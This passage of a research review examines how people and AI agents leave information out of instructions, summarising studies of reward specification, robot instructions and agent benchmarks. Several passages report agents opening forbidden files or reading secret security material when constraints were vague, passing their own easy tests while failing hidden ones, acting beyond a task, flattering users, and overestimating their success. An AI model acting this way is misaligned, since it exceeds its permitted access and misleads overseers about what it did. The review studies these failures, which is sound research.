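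The message-reading dogs did little better than the far-sighted one, which is harder to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' view that people treat rewards as messages. If people do, these dogs should have been the easiest to teach. They probably weren't because they were slow to abandon old lessons. Suppose a teacher twice gives a dog 1 point for going left, then punishes it with −1 for going left again. The dog that ignored the future gave its latest feedback 90% of the weight, so its score for "left" goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to −0.80, and it stops going left. The dog that adds up messages still has a score of +1, and the one that averages them has +0.33, so both keep going left. People may expect a learner to obey their latest signal more than to work out what they meant overall.

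Participants who saw a preview of what a reward would do before giving it needed slightly fewer steps when they succeeded, but they did not succeed detectably more often. So not knowing a reward's immediate effect was probably not people's main difficulty. They could still have been unaware of what a series of rewards would do, which the preview did not show.

Chuang and colleagues did not ask participants how well they expected each dog to learn, so this study does not measure an overestimation gap either. The comparison between learners also calls for caution. The researchers excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because these dogs had learned in fewer steps than an ideal teacher needs on average. They attributed the fast learning to luck, but some types of learner may have offered more chances for luck than others.

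### Non-experts who included too much

People who assume that a machine already knows what they know are likely to tell it too little. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) expected participants to do this but found the opposite.

Their participants, most of whom had never taken a course in AI, watched a video of a robot or a self-driving car and then wrote a specification that would produce the same behaviour. In one version they ticked the facts that should be true at the end, such as where a suitcase should be. In the other they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was true. The researchers classified the answers as follows:

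- A specification is misspecified if the behaviour in the video is not optimal under it.
- It is underspecified if that behaviour is optimal but some other behaviour is too.
- It is overspecified if it allows only that behaviour, but a smaller specification would have done the same. Size means the number of facts in a goal, or the number of scores in a reward that are not zero.

By these definitions, underspecified and overspecified answers are both correct. Fifteen people completed three tasks each, which gave 45 goals and 45 rewards.

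| Result | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with nothing extra | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 | 16 |
| Correct but underspecified | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong | 37 | 24 |

Among the correct answers, 22 were overspecified and 4 underspecified. The wrong answers matter more, because there were 61 of them and a specification with something vital missing would count as wrong. A common mistake was to tick "the robot is holding the suitcase" because it was true for part of the video, even though the robot had put it down by the end. According to the paper's text, 75% of the wrong goals contained incorrect additions and hardly any lacked a fact. The paper gives the share lacking one as 0.027%, which is impossible with 37 answers and probably means 1 of them, or 2.7%. One of its tables also describes the wrong answers as ones that "gave subset", which contradicts the text.

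Much of this was confusion about the task. In a follow-up with five participants, the researchers changed the videos to point out which facts had stopped being true, and 27% of goals were wrong, compared with 82% before. In another follow-up, 15 people completed one simplified task each, and a third of the goals and a third of the rewards were wrong. Both samples were small, but every correct answer in them was overspecified.

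Participants' ratings of their own performance come closest to a measure of miscalibration. They felt more successful with goals than with rewards, rating themselves 14.2 and 10.2 on a scale where 20 is apparently best, although they got 18% of the goals right and 47% of the rewards. This suggests that a familiar format can make people feel they have been clear, much as familiar words did for the listeners in Ren and colleagues' experiments. But participants were not predicting how often the robot would do what they wanted, so their ratings and the percentages can't be subtracted from each other.

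A separate group of 15 people read specifications and chose which of three videos matched each one. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% of the time for rewards. Because they had not written the specifications, this does not show that writers can foresee what their own specifications will do.

### When the form supplies the conditions

Rani and colleagues' result counts against a simple claim that people always specify too little. It is much less informative about forgetting, because participants chose from a complete list of six or seven facts. They only had to recognise that a condition mattered, not think of it themselves, and ticking one more box took almost no effort. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold where people cannot easily list every fact.

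The video removed another opportunity for egocentric bias. Participants were describing behaviour that someone else had chosen, and everything they needed to know was on the screen, so they had no habits or background knowledge of their own to take for granted. By contrast, the manager who wants an agent to close "inactive" accounts has no form that lists the meanings her colleagues would give the word.

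Other experiments have the same limitation. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee by choosing between possible movements. The robot began with an incomplete model of the task, but the researchers told participants all four objectives, including keeping the mug away from a laptop. The experiment therefore could not show whether people would have thought of the laptop themselves.

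The designers of published rewards for self-driving cars came closer to writing from scratch. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 papers and found that in at least 13, the reward covered how the car drove, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as the results it should achieve. Their checklist of common flaws includes missing attributes, which for a car might be fuel use or passenger comfort. But readers cannot tell from a published reward whether its designer forgot fuel use or decided it did not matter in a simulator.

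As language models take over the writing of rewards, people may more often have to say what they want without guidance. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), researchers gave a system one deliberately vague sentence about winning races, obeying the rules and being a good sport, and it wrote and tested rewards for a racing game. Such a system would have helped most of Booth's experts, because the person no longer has to know how an algorithm adds up points. But they still have to decide what to put in the sentence, and nothing reminds them of what they left out. Guided methods, such as the one in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), help non-experts work out which outcomes to measure.

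An experiment could separate forgetting from the other explanations by giving people a task they know well and having half write their conditions on a blank page and half choose them from a list. The first group would then see the list and mark any conditions they considered essential but had not written down. The researchers would also have to ask why, since some people may have left a condition out on purpose because they expected the machine to supply it. They could also ask people beforehand to predict how often the machine would do what they wanted, which none of these studies did.

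## Studies of how people and AI agents hand tasks to AI systems

When people write instructions in their own words, they write more for bigger tasks, but the instructions grow much less than the tasks do. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 college students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or clearing away toys, and collected 750 instructions. The students wrote in a blank box, so they could leave anything out, whereas the participants in Rani and colleagues' study ticked facts on a form.

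Xu and Wu asked the students to write what they would naturally say to another person rather than to a robot, because people might speak more literally to a machine. They also did not ask the students to predict whether their instructions would work. The study is good evidence of what people leave unsaid to a human listener, but it does not show whether they overestimate how much a machine will understand.

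### Three measures of what an instruction leaves unsaid

Xu and Wu divide each task into steps, and each step into an action, an object and a destination. Moving a banana and an apple into a bowl takes two steps, so it has six parts. They then calculate three numbers:

- Coverage is the share of parts that the instruction mentions at all, even if the listener has to look at the scene to work out what it refers to.
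- Groundedness is the share of parts that the instruction states directly.
- Decomposition is the number of steps the instruction names separately, divided by the number of steps in the task.

"Put all the fruit in the bowl" mentions all six parts, so its coverage is 1. The listener has to look to see which objects are fruit, so only four of the six parts are direct, and groundedness is 0.67. The instruction gives one step for a task that has two, so decomposition is 0.5.

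| Steps in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The values in the last two columns fall steeply, mostly because students replaced lists with short descriptions rather than because they forgot things. They still mentioned about three quarters of the parts in the longest tasks. "All the toys" scores only 0.20 for decomposition if there are five toys, yet a person who can see the toys needs nothing more.

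This looks more like saving effort than like egocentric bias. When one rule, such as "all the black objects", covered every step, only 12% of instructions listed the steps one by one, compared with 63% when no such rule existed. That comparison is weaker than it seems because the three tasks without a rule all involved just a banana and a Rubik's cube, and listing two objects takes little work. As in Rani and colleagues' study, the videos also showed people everything they needed to know, so they had no private knowledge to take for granted.

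### What each omission cost the robots

Xu and Wu had a language model write instructions of each type for the robots, rather than using the students' own, so that they could change one feature at a time. The generated instructions were hard to tell from the students'. When 20 other people were shown a student's instruction beside a generated one, they picked out the student's 52.8% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

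The researchers then tested three models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The tests covered 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts per instruction. These are the results for π0.5, the most successful of the three.

| Instruction | Success | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, everything stated | 38.0% | – |
| Refers to things by their place in the scene ("the bowl on the left") | 35.2% | 2.8 |
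| Gives the result, not the action ("The banana should be in the bowl") | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Omits the object and destination | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| Gives only the purpose ("I need room on this table") | 22.8% | 15.2 |
| Tasks with several steps, everything stated | 23.5% | – |
| Groups steps under one verb | 15.9% | 7.6 |
| Describes the objects as a set ("all the fruit") | 13.1% | 10.4 |

Across the three models, each step that an instruction did not name separately lowered performance by 4.4 to 5.2 points, and each missing part lowered it by 3.6 to 4.8. A part that the robot could work out by looking lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.6, so the drop in groundedness, from 0.89 to 0.27, should do fairly little harm for each part affected. The drop in decomposition is more serious, because people shorten instructions by merging steps into phrases like "all the fruit", which the robots were bad at breaking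 into separate movements.

The table also shows how easily a researcher could mismeasure the overestimation gap. Suppose someone omits the object and destination from an instruction and expects the robot to succeed 80% of the time. It succeeds 26.9% of the time, so the gap is 53.1 points. But the robot would have succeeded only 38.0% of the time with a complete instruction, so only 11.1 points of the gap come from the omission. The other 42 points come from overestimating how good the robot is at moving things.

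Some failures depend on how people deliver an instruction as well as what it includes. When Xu and Wu gave π0-FAST, another of the models, the same complete instructions one step at a time, its success rate on multi-step tasks rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. A person whose robot fails may reasonably but wrongly conclude that they explained the task badly.

### Writing for a machine instead of a colleague

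Xu and Wu's guess that people would be more explicit with a machine has some support. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals from their own institution to describe a project lasting a few months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They had 20 minutes for each description, and the order varied. The descriptions for the AI system averaged 346 words, and those for the human colleague averaged 175.

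The instructions also differed in content. Participants gave colleagues a goal and a reason to care about it, and trusted them to work out how to reach it. They gave the AI system templates, lists of deliverables and rules about when to stop and check in. Eight of the 16 told it where to look for information. One participant worried that an AI system told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

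These people did not assume that the machine shared their background knowledge. They said current AI follows instructions literally and misses what the user meant. This is evidence against the second link in the chain, that people overestimate how well AI systems understand them, at least for experienced users who stop to think about it. It also fits Mustajoki's view that people are more careful with a listener who is plainly different from them.

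Still, the study probably exaggerates the difference. Someone who has to write both versions in one sitting will look for ways to make them different. The participants were also experienced early adopters, so they may have learned their caution from earlier failures.

A longer specification isn't necessarily more complete. Participants said afterwards that their specifications felt complete, but nobody ran any of them, and 346 words is not much to describe months of work. People who expect a machine to take them literally may spell out every condition they can think of and still miss others.

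### Games with a partner who may be a machine

People also say more to a machine partner during a conversation. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. In each round, one partner described a figure, the other picked it out of a grid, and both then saw whether the choice was right. Each of the 109 students in the first experiment played with either another student or OpenAI's model GPT-5, without being told which.

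Pairs of students improved from 81% to 93% accuracy and shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6 by settling on names such as "the ice skater". Pairs of a student and GPT-5 improved from 54% to only about 70%, and their descriptions were still about 30 words long. Students adapted by writing longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, but this did not close the gap in accuracy.

Two copies of GPT-5 playing together improved from 56% to 99% accuracy, so the model could learn from the history of a game. But their descriptions barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a similar way of seeing the figures before they can agree on names for them. People mostly used analogies, while GPT-5 mostly described shapes or combined shapes with analogies. When GPT-5 described figures to a student, it was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked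 than one that had failed.

In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short analogies, as people do. Its games with students became slightly more accurate but were still much less accurate than games between students. Students' impressions changed much more. They took the model for a human 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the ordinary version, and rated it more helpful and adaptable. A human style may therefore raise people's expectations of a system more than it improves the system's understanding. However, the students gave their ratings after playing, so the ratings are not predictions and may have risen partly because the results were slightly better.

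In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs could talk freely while a director described 12 similar baskets and a matcher put them in the right order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets. Human participants knew that their partner might be an AI system, in this case GPT-5.2.

When people worked in pairs, their accuracy rose from 80% to more than 90%, and they used fewer words each round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and did not improve, although these pairs used the most words and turns. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points each round. Some of these people asked clarifying questions at first, then seemed to give up.

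Some of that decline had causes other than a failure to build common ground. GPT-5.2 sometimes started describing the baskets in the wrong order, which would make any matcher fail. The researchers had also switched off its reasoning to keep the conversation quick. Without reasoning, pairs of GPT-5.2 models fell from 92% to 77% over the four rounds, but in a few further runs with some reasoning allowed, they ended at 92% or above. Much stronger models have come out since, and they may do better with people too.

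In both games, people had many chances to find out that their partner was struggling. Jones and colleagues' participants saw every mistake immediately, and 83% of those playing with the ordinary GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI system. Someone who writes a prompt for a product, or a reward for training, gets much less feedback. The games are therefore better evidence that people adapt to problems they can see than that they anticipate problems.

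### What users say about their own instructions

Novices are often unsure how much to tell an AI agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who had never used an AI agent. Each tried two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used OpenAI's Operator or Manus, both commercial agents, while thinking aloud.

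One participant described the error this report covers almost exactly, saying that something obvious to a person may not be obvious to the AI, so "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

Other participants made the opposite mistake. One expected to have to supply source material for the slides, and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Some typed in only the first step, planning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very detailed prompts in case the agent did the wrong thing. These people had no settled idea of what the agent could do, so their errors went in both directions, whereas egocentric bias should push people mainly towards saying too little.

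Some preferences were also hard to put into words. Several participants wanted to choose their own flights because the right choice depended on a combination of the number of stops, the time of day and their frequent-flyer miles. They knew that they had left something out, and why. Another participant asked for slides about bats and got a series of photographs with almost no text. The agent seemed to treat its user as an expert on bats, so in this case the listener, rather than the speaker, misjudged what they both knew.

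Much larger collections of complaints reveal little about instructions that users left out. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 6,623 reports of agents doing delegated work in ways that users did not expect. In 13.0% of the reports, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, so a missing instruction cannot be the cause. In another 7.5% it acted outside the task, and in 4.2% it did something consequential without asking. In these last two groups, the user may not have stated a limit, or the agent may have ignored one. The categories don't distinguish between these possibilities because they describe only what the agent did.

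The percentages are also a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, first asking them to recall a failure and then showing them examples of particular kinds. The number of users who had experienced a kind of failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03) or how often users recalled it unprompted (−0.06). For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about agents flattering their users said it had happened to them, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

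That is a serious problem for any study that asks people what they left out of an instruction. Users who can't recall failures they saw are even less likely to report a condition they never thought of. Interviews work well for learning what people believe about a machine and why they write as they do, but to find omissions, researchers need the instruction and some independent record of what the person wanted.

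Users also learn only from the failures they notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure in the survey, those that people rated as more severe also tended to be rated as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Shome and colleagues found that when Operator froze without an error message, many users did not realise that anything had failed. If the worst failures are the hardest to see, people will learn from experience to add the conditions that prevent small annoyances before the ones that prevent disasters. However, the survey measured only impressions of how noticeable failures are, and people who had experienced a failure rated it as both milder and easier to spot.

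When Mittal and colleagues asked what people would do differently in the long run, the most common answer (36%) was to change the instructions. One user, whose agent had changed more than it should have, became "very explicit about scope boundaries". This suggests that users at least partly blame their wording. But they may also change the wording because it is the easiest thing to change. Someone whose agent ignores a clear instruction can't retrain the model, so they repeat the instruction more firmly.

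### Instructions written by AI agents

AI agents increasingly write instructions for other AI agents and, like people, they leave things out. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models build agents for businesses. A model interviewed a simulated client, then built an agent to do a job such as checking contracts against company policy. In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrator agent ran the project and passed the programming to a helper. The helper saw only what the orchestrator wrote to it, and each message started a new conversation.

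Most information lost in such a hand-off is hard to count, so the researchers looked for details with an exact name, such as "file_data", the label under which the finished program would receive a document. The orchestrator always had this label in its instructions, but if it did not pass the label on, the helper had to guess it.

In one case, the orchestrator told the helper that the document's text was "whatever is in the input". The helper's code looked for the text under three other labels, so the finished program never read the contracts it was supposed to check.

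Srivastava and colleagues examined 292 builds by seven models, and 29 of them (9.9%) lost the label in this way. The rate was 23% among the 126 builds that had to handle attached documents. In the contract-checking task, builds that lost the label scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The true rate of lost information must be higher, because the count covers only one kind of detail and leaves out cases where the orchestrator passed the label on too late.

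This appears to be the curse of knowledge. The orchestrator has information that the helper lacks, but writes instructions as though the helper had it too.

But the cause may be different. The curse of knowledge makes a fact seem too obvious to mention, so a writer who has just reread the fact should be no more likely to state it. Yet the orchestrators lost the label in only 1 of 42 builds in a task about customer calls, where the task description repeated it, and in 24 of 42 in the contract-checking task, where it did not. This looks more like losing track of a detail than assuming that everyone knows it. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

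Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, two of the strongest models tested, never lost the label in 18 builds each, while the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B, lost it in 8 of 18. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that weaker models are worse at keeping track of details over a long task. The instructions to the orchestrator may also have contributed. It was told to include relevant context, but also that the helper "handles implementation details", and a label in a data file sounds like one.

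The main rival explanation for people, that they are saving effort, also fits poorly here. Jones and colleagues point out that a language model has no built-in reason to be brief, and the pairs of GPT-5 models in their first experiment kept using more than 50 words long after a few would have been enough. The orchestrator may still have had reason to summarise, since people usually want a summary in a message to a colleague.

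A direct test would resemble those used with people. Before sending each message, the orchestrator would estimate how likely the helper was to read the documents correctly. A second copy of the same model, shown the message but not the label, would estimate this too. If the orchestrator was more confident than the copy about messages that lacked the label, its private knowledge would be distorting its judgement. If both were equally confident, the orchestrator might instead be overestimating the helper. If the orchestrator recognised at once that the label was missing, it had probably just forgotten to include it.

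The study's closest parallel to an overestimation gap is in the finished agents' test scores. Models could write their own tests and use them to improve the agents they had built. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but only 3.2 points on the researchers' hidden tests. Among all builds where models could write their own tests, 65% achieved a near-perfect score on those tests.

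The 13.7-point difference is not strictly an overestimation gap, because those scores are not predictions of being understood. The difference probably arose partly because the tests were too few and too easy, as half of the test sets had about seven examples or fewer. Another likely reason is that a builder who misses a requirement will also leave it out of the tests. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, drew out only 65% of the requirements that the simulated client would have revealed if asked, while human builders drew out 83%. An agent could fail to meet any of the remaining 35% and still pass if its tests left them out too.

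Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a second model the client's full requirements and having it write the same number of tests. If agents still scored almost as well, the original tests were probably just too few. If scores fell mainly on requirements that the builder had never asked about, the builder had left those requirements out of its tests too.

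## Tests that remove information from instructions and watch what the AI does

Xu and Wu's robots often failed even with complete instructions, so a failure alone does not show that anything was missing. Researchers can measure what an omission costs by taking a task with a complete description, deleting one kind of information and running the same system on both versions. They judge both results against the complete description:

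cost of an omission = success with the complete instruction − success with the incomplete one

In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), coding agents build software from deliberately vague descriptions, and the best of six models scores 38.2% overall. The agents may have lost points because they missed requirements or because they couldn't write the software, so the researchers also varied how much of the requirements the agents could see.

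### Removing goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 48 practical tasks, such as counting the lines in a file or finding a meeting time across time zones. Each complete request had a goal (what to produce), context (where to find the inputs and how to submit the result) and constraints (what the agent must not do or open). The researchers wrote six weaker versions of each request, each with one of these parts either vague or missing. They tested five models, each in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

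| Request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked the user something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
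| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the request left out the goal, 80.0% of runs ended with the task unfinished and no constraint broken. The user then gets a question or an incomplete result, and can tell that something went wrong. When the request left out the constraints, agents finished the task about as often as with a complete request, but every finished run broke at least one constraint.

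The 4.7% compliance figure probably exaggerates the effect of forgetting a constraint, because the researchers did more than delete one. In the meeting task, the complete version described one tool as unnecessary and as exporting protected credentials. The version without constraints described the same tool's output as "the complete validation packet for this task", and the request told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A careful human assistant might well have opened the packet too. None of the six versions tests what happens when a user forgets a rule but the tools still carry accurate warnings.

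The missing goals are artificial in a different way. Few people would send a request like the one in the line-counting task, which named the input file and listed some things the agent must not do, but left out the goal. The vague version, which asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, is a more believable mistake. Agents finished only 25.9% of tasks with vague goals.

### Why a missing constraint is harder to notice

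Someone who checks only the finished work may not notice that the agent broke a rule. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times, six with the complete request and six with vague constraints. In five of those runs it broke the rules on what it could open, and in one it read both internal metadata and secret security material. All 12 reports were identical to the last character, so the violations showed only in the record of the agent's actions.

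Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs a developer has to inspect to discover an unstated requirement:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here s is the chance of discovery the developer wants, r is the share of cases to which the requirement applies, v is how often the system violates it in those cases, and n is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of cases, the system violates it half the time, and the developer notices every violation, she needs to inspect 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of discovering the requirement. If violations appear only in the action log, which she reads one time in ten, n is 10% and she needs to inspect 299.

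Egocentric bias could make n even smaller. If a developer leaves out a rule against opening a colleague's private files because she assumes an agent would never do that, she also has little reason to check the log for violations.

### Requirements that users expect without stating them

A missing constraint does less harm if the agent can work it out. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested whether agents could do this on a simulated iPhone, with requests that left out an underlying goal, a risk of permanent damage, a privacy boundary or a need related to disability or age. Agents could look around the phone for the information they needed but could not ask the user. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent has to combine the stereo channels, or each person will hear only half the sound. It also has to centre the volume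 balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes.

To pass a scenario, an agent had to meet every criterion. GPT-5.2-pro passed 48.3% of scenarios and met 72.7% of the criteria on average. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs by all the models and found agents that acted without exploring, switched on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or never checked whether a change should be temporary. As of March 2026, the leaderboard from their company, Labelbox, covered 30 models, led by Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.2%.

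The main results include no runs in which the request stated everything, so they don't show how much of the failure came from the omission. The choice of scenarios also limits what the results show about egocentric bias. Two experts had to agree that users in general would share each expectation. This requirement makes the test fair to the agents, but it excludes facts that are obvious only to the person writing the request, which are the ones egocentric bias should lead people to leave out.

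*EnigmaForge* (2026) tests newer models with and without a statement of the problem they have to solve. Without the statement, GPT-6 Astra found the problem and took the right action in 80.1% of cases, and adding the statement made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in only 22.0% of cases without it, although it ranked second among all the models at working out the facts. Three models scored below 5%. So the best models can now make up for some omissions almost completely, but a user can't assume that every strong model will. For most models, stating the problem also helped more as the cases became larger.

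An agent may also infer a requirement and ignore it. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, notes that training on tests doesn't reward behaviour the tests don't check, and that harnesses often include instructions to change as little as possible. An agent that does this may have understood the user well, and explaining the background better would not help much.

### What researchers left out of their questions

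Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, based their deletions on what real users had left out. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information included a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

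The 176 cases don't show how often people leave things out, because the researchers collected only questions that had failed the first time. They also don't show that the users already knew the missing information when they first asked. A user may have learned the right technical term, for example, from reading the disappointing report.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from almost 900 benchmark questions, and ran three agents on both versions. Removing all three kinds lowered the quality of the answers by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing only one kind usually lowered it less. On one benchmark, an agent called DR Tulu scored 0.79 with the complete questions, 0.69 without preferences, 0.62 without scope, 0.57 without precise terms and 0.29 with all three removed. The results for removing one kind are probably closer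 to ordinary use, since only 21% of the real users' incomplete questions lacked more than one kind of information.

One question was about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But removing detail didn't always lower the score. When "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", the agent guessed both materials and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

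The agents' citations supported their claims about as often as before. A user who left out the tonsils would therefore get a well-sourced answer to a different question, and checking the sources would not reveal the mistake. A doctor would probably notice that the report was about lungs, but someone who used the agent because they knew little about the subject might not.

### How older models handled unstated requirements

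Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their percentages are out of date, but they compared stating a requirement with omitting it more closely than the newer tests do. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each of their main prompts stated ten of the 20, and they checked the outputs against all 20. They rotated which ten a prompt contained, so they could compare how often models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it was omitted.

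Leaving a requirement out of the instructions lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Models still met 41.1% of unstated requirements almost perfectly, and did best on those that suit almost any answer, such as formatting. On two additional tasks, health advice and lesson planning, they met only 25.1% of unstated requirements almost perfectly.

A developer who leaves out a requirement because the model already meets it may be right at the time, but a later version of the model may not meet it. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of models, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20 points less likely to be met, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that were easy to skim.

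Stating every requirement also caused problems, because adding one can make the model neglect another. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as explaining code to a beginner and describing all its error handling, but models also dropped requirements that had no obvious conflict with the rest.

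Yang and colleagues tried two automatic ways of improving these long prompts. One rewrote and reorganised the prompt, using a separate check for each requirement, and raised accuracy by 5.8 points. The other searched for the best subset of requirements to state, which raised accuracy by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Both started from a complete list of requirements and a way to test each one, so neither would help a developer identify a requirement they had never thought of.

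### What developers choose to write down

Some of the requirements Yang and colleagues tested came from prompts that developers had published. Models met 65.2% of these without being told, compared with 41.1% of requirements overall. At first sight, this counts against the claim that people leave out whatever seems obvious to them, since these developers wrote down many requirements that models would have met anyway.

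But only 3 of the 21 requirements taken from the same prompts were conditional, meaning that they applied only in particular circumstances, compared with 21 of the 39 from other sources. The developer of the travel prompt told the model to be friendly and enthusiastic, which it would probably have been anyway, but did not mention visas. A developer picturing a typical customer will naturally think about tone. Like Horton and Keysar's speakers, who said "the big triangle" when "the triangle" would have done, these developers may have included unnecessary detail about the situation they were picturing and said too little about other situations.

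More mundane explanations are possible. A language model proposed the other 39 requirements after the researchers told it to look for likely failures, such as forgotten warnings, so it was bound to suggest more conditions. Companies also train models on the kinds of request that people make most often, which would turn common instructions into default behaviour. And a developer may deliberately state an easy requirement in case the next update stops the model from meeting it by default. The 65.2% figure shows that many instructions were redundant for the models tested, but it does not establish that their writers misjudged the models.

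### Agents that do not notice or do not ask

A listener can repair an omission before it does any harm by asking a question. Huang and colleagues' agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs when the instructions lacked a goal, but in only 4.9% when they lacked constraints. An agent can't proceed without a goal, but it can carry on without constraints, and nothing in the task forces it to consider whether any are missing.

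The harness greatly affected how often a model asked questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47.3% of its incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness, but in only 3.0% in the OpenClaw harness. A user who has learned how readily a model asks questions in one product may therefore misjudge the same model in another, even without egocentric bias.

Wen and colleagues' research agents rarely asked either. When all three kinds of information were removed, they showed no sign of noticing a gap in 48% to 93% of runs. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents in at most 2%. Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four comparisons, those answers lost more quality than answers where the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. Agents may notice only the largest gaps, which are the hardest to guess correctly, so stating an assumption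 may not be what made those answers worse.

Agents also overestimate their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then read the finished code for each task and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap in points |
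|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 |

These gaps resemble those of the human listeners who thought they had understood far more than they had. But the tasks were ordinary programming problems with nothing deleted from their descriptions, and the models overestimated the quality of the code rather than how well they had understood a person. As with the hard listening tasks, low success rates also left much more room for estimates to be too high than too low.

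The results still matter for incomplete instructions, because an agent needs some sense of when it is likely to fail to ask at the right moment. Kaddour and colleagues found little sign of such a sense. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 for estimates partway through the work, its confidence fell in 97% of cases, but by similar amounts whether it went on to succeed or fail. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would interrupt its user constantly.

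A second opinion from a different model may not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code almost equally, so the model got no better at telling them apart.

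### Who chose the deletions

In all of these tests except part of Wen and colleagues' study, researchers or their language models decided what to leave out. The tests therefore measure how much harm an omission does once someone has made it, but not how often people make it. The harm in practice depends on both. Removing the goal lowered the success of Huang and colleagues' agents by 64.0 points, and removing the constraints lowered it by 76.5, so the two omissions were about equally serious in the tests. If people forgot the goal in one request out of 200 and a constraint in one out of five, however, the average loss per request would be 0.3 points for goals and 15.3 for constraints.

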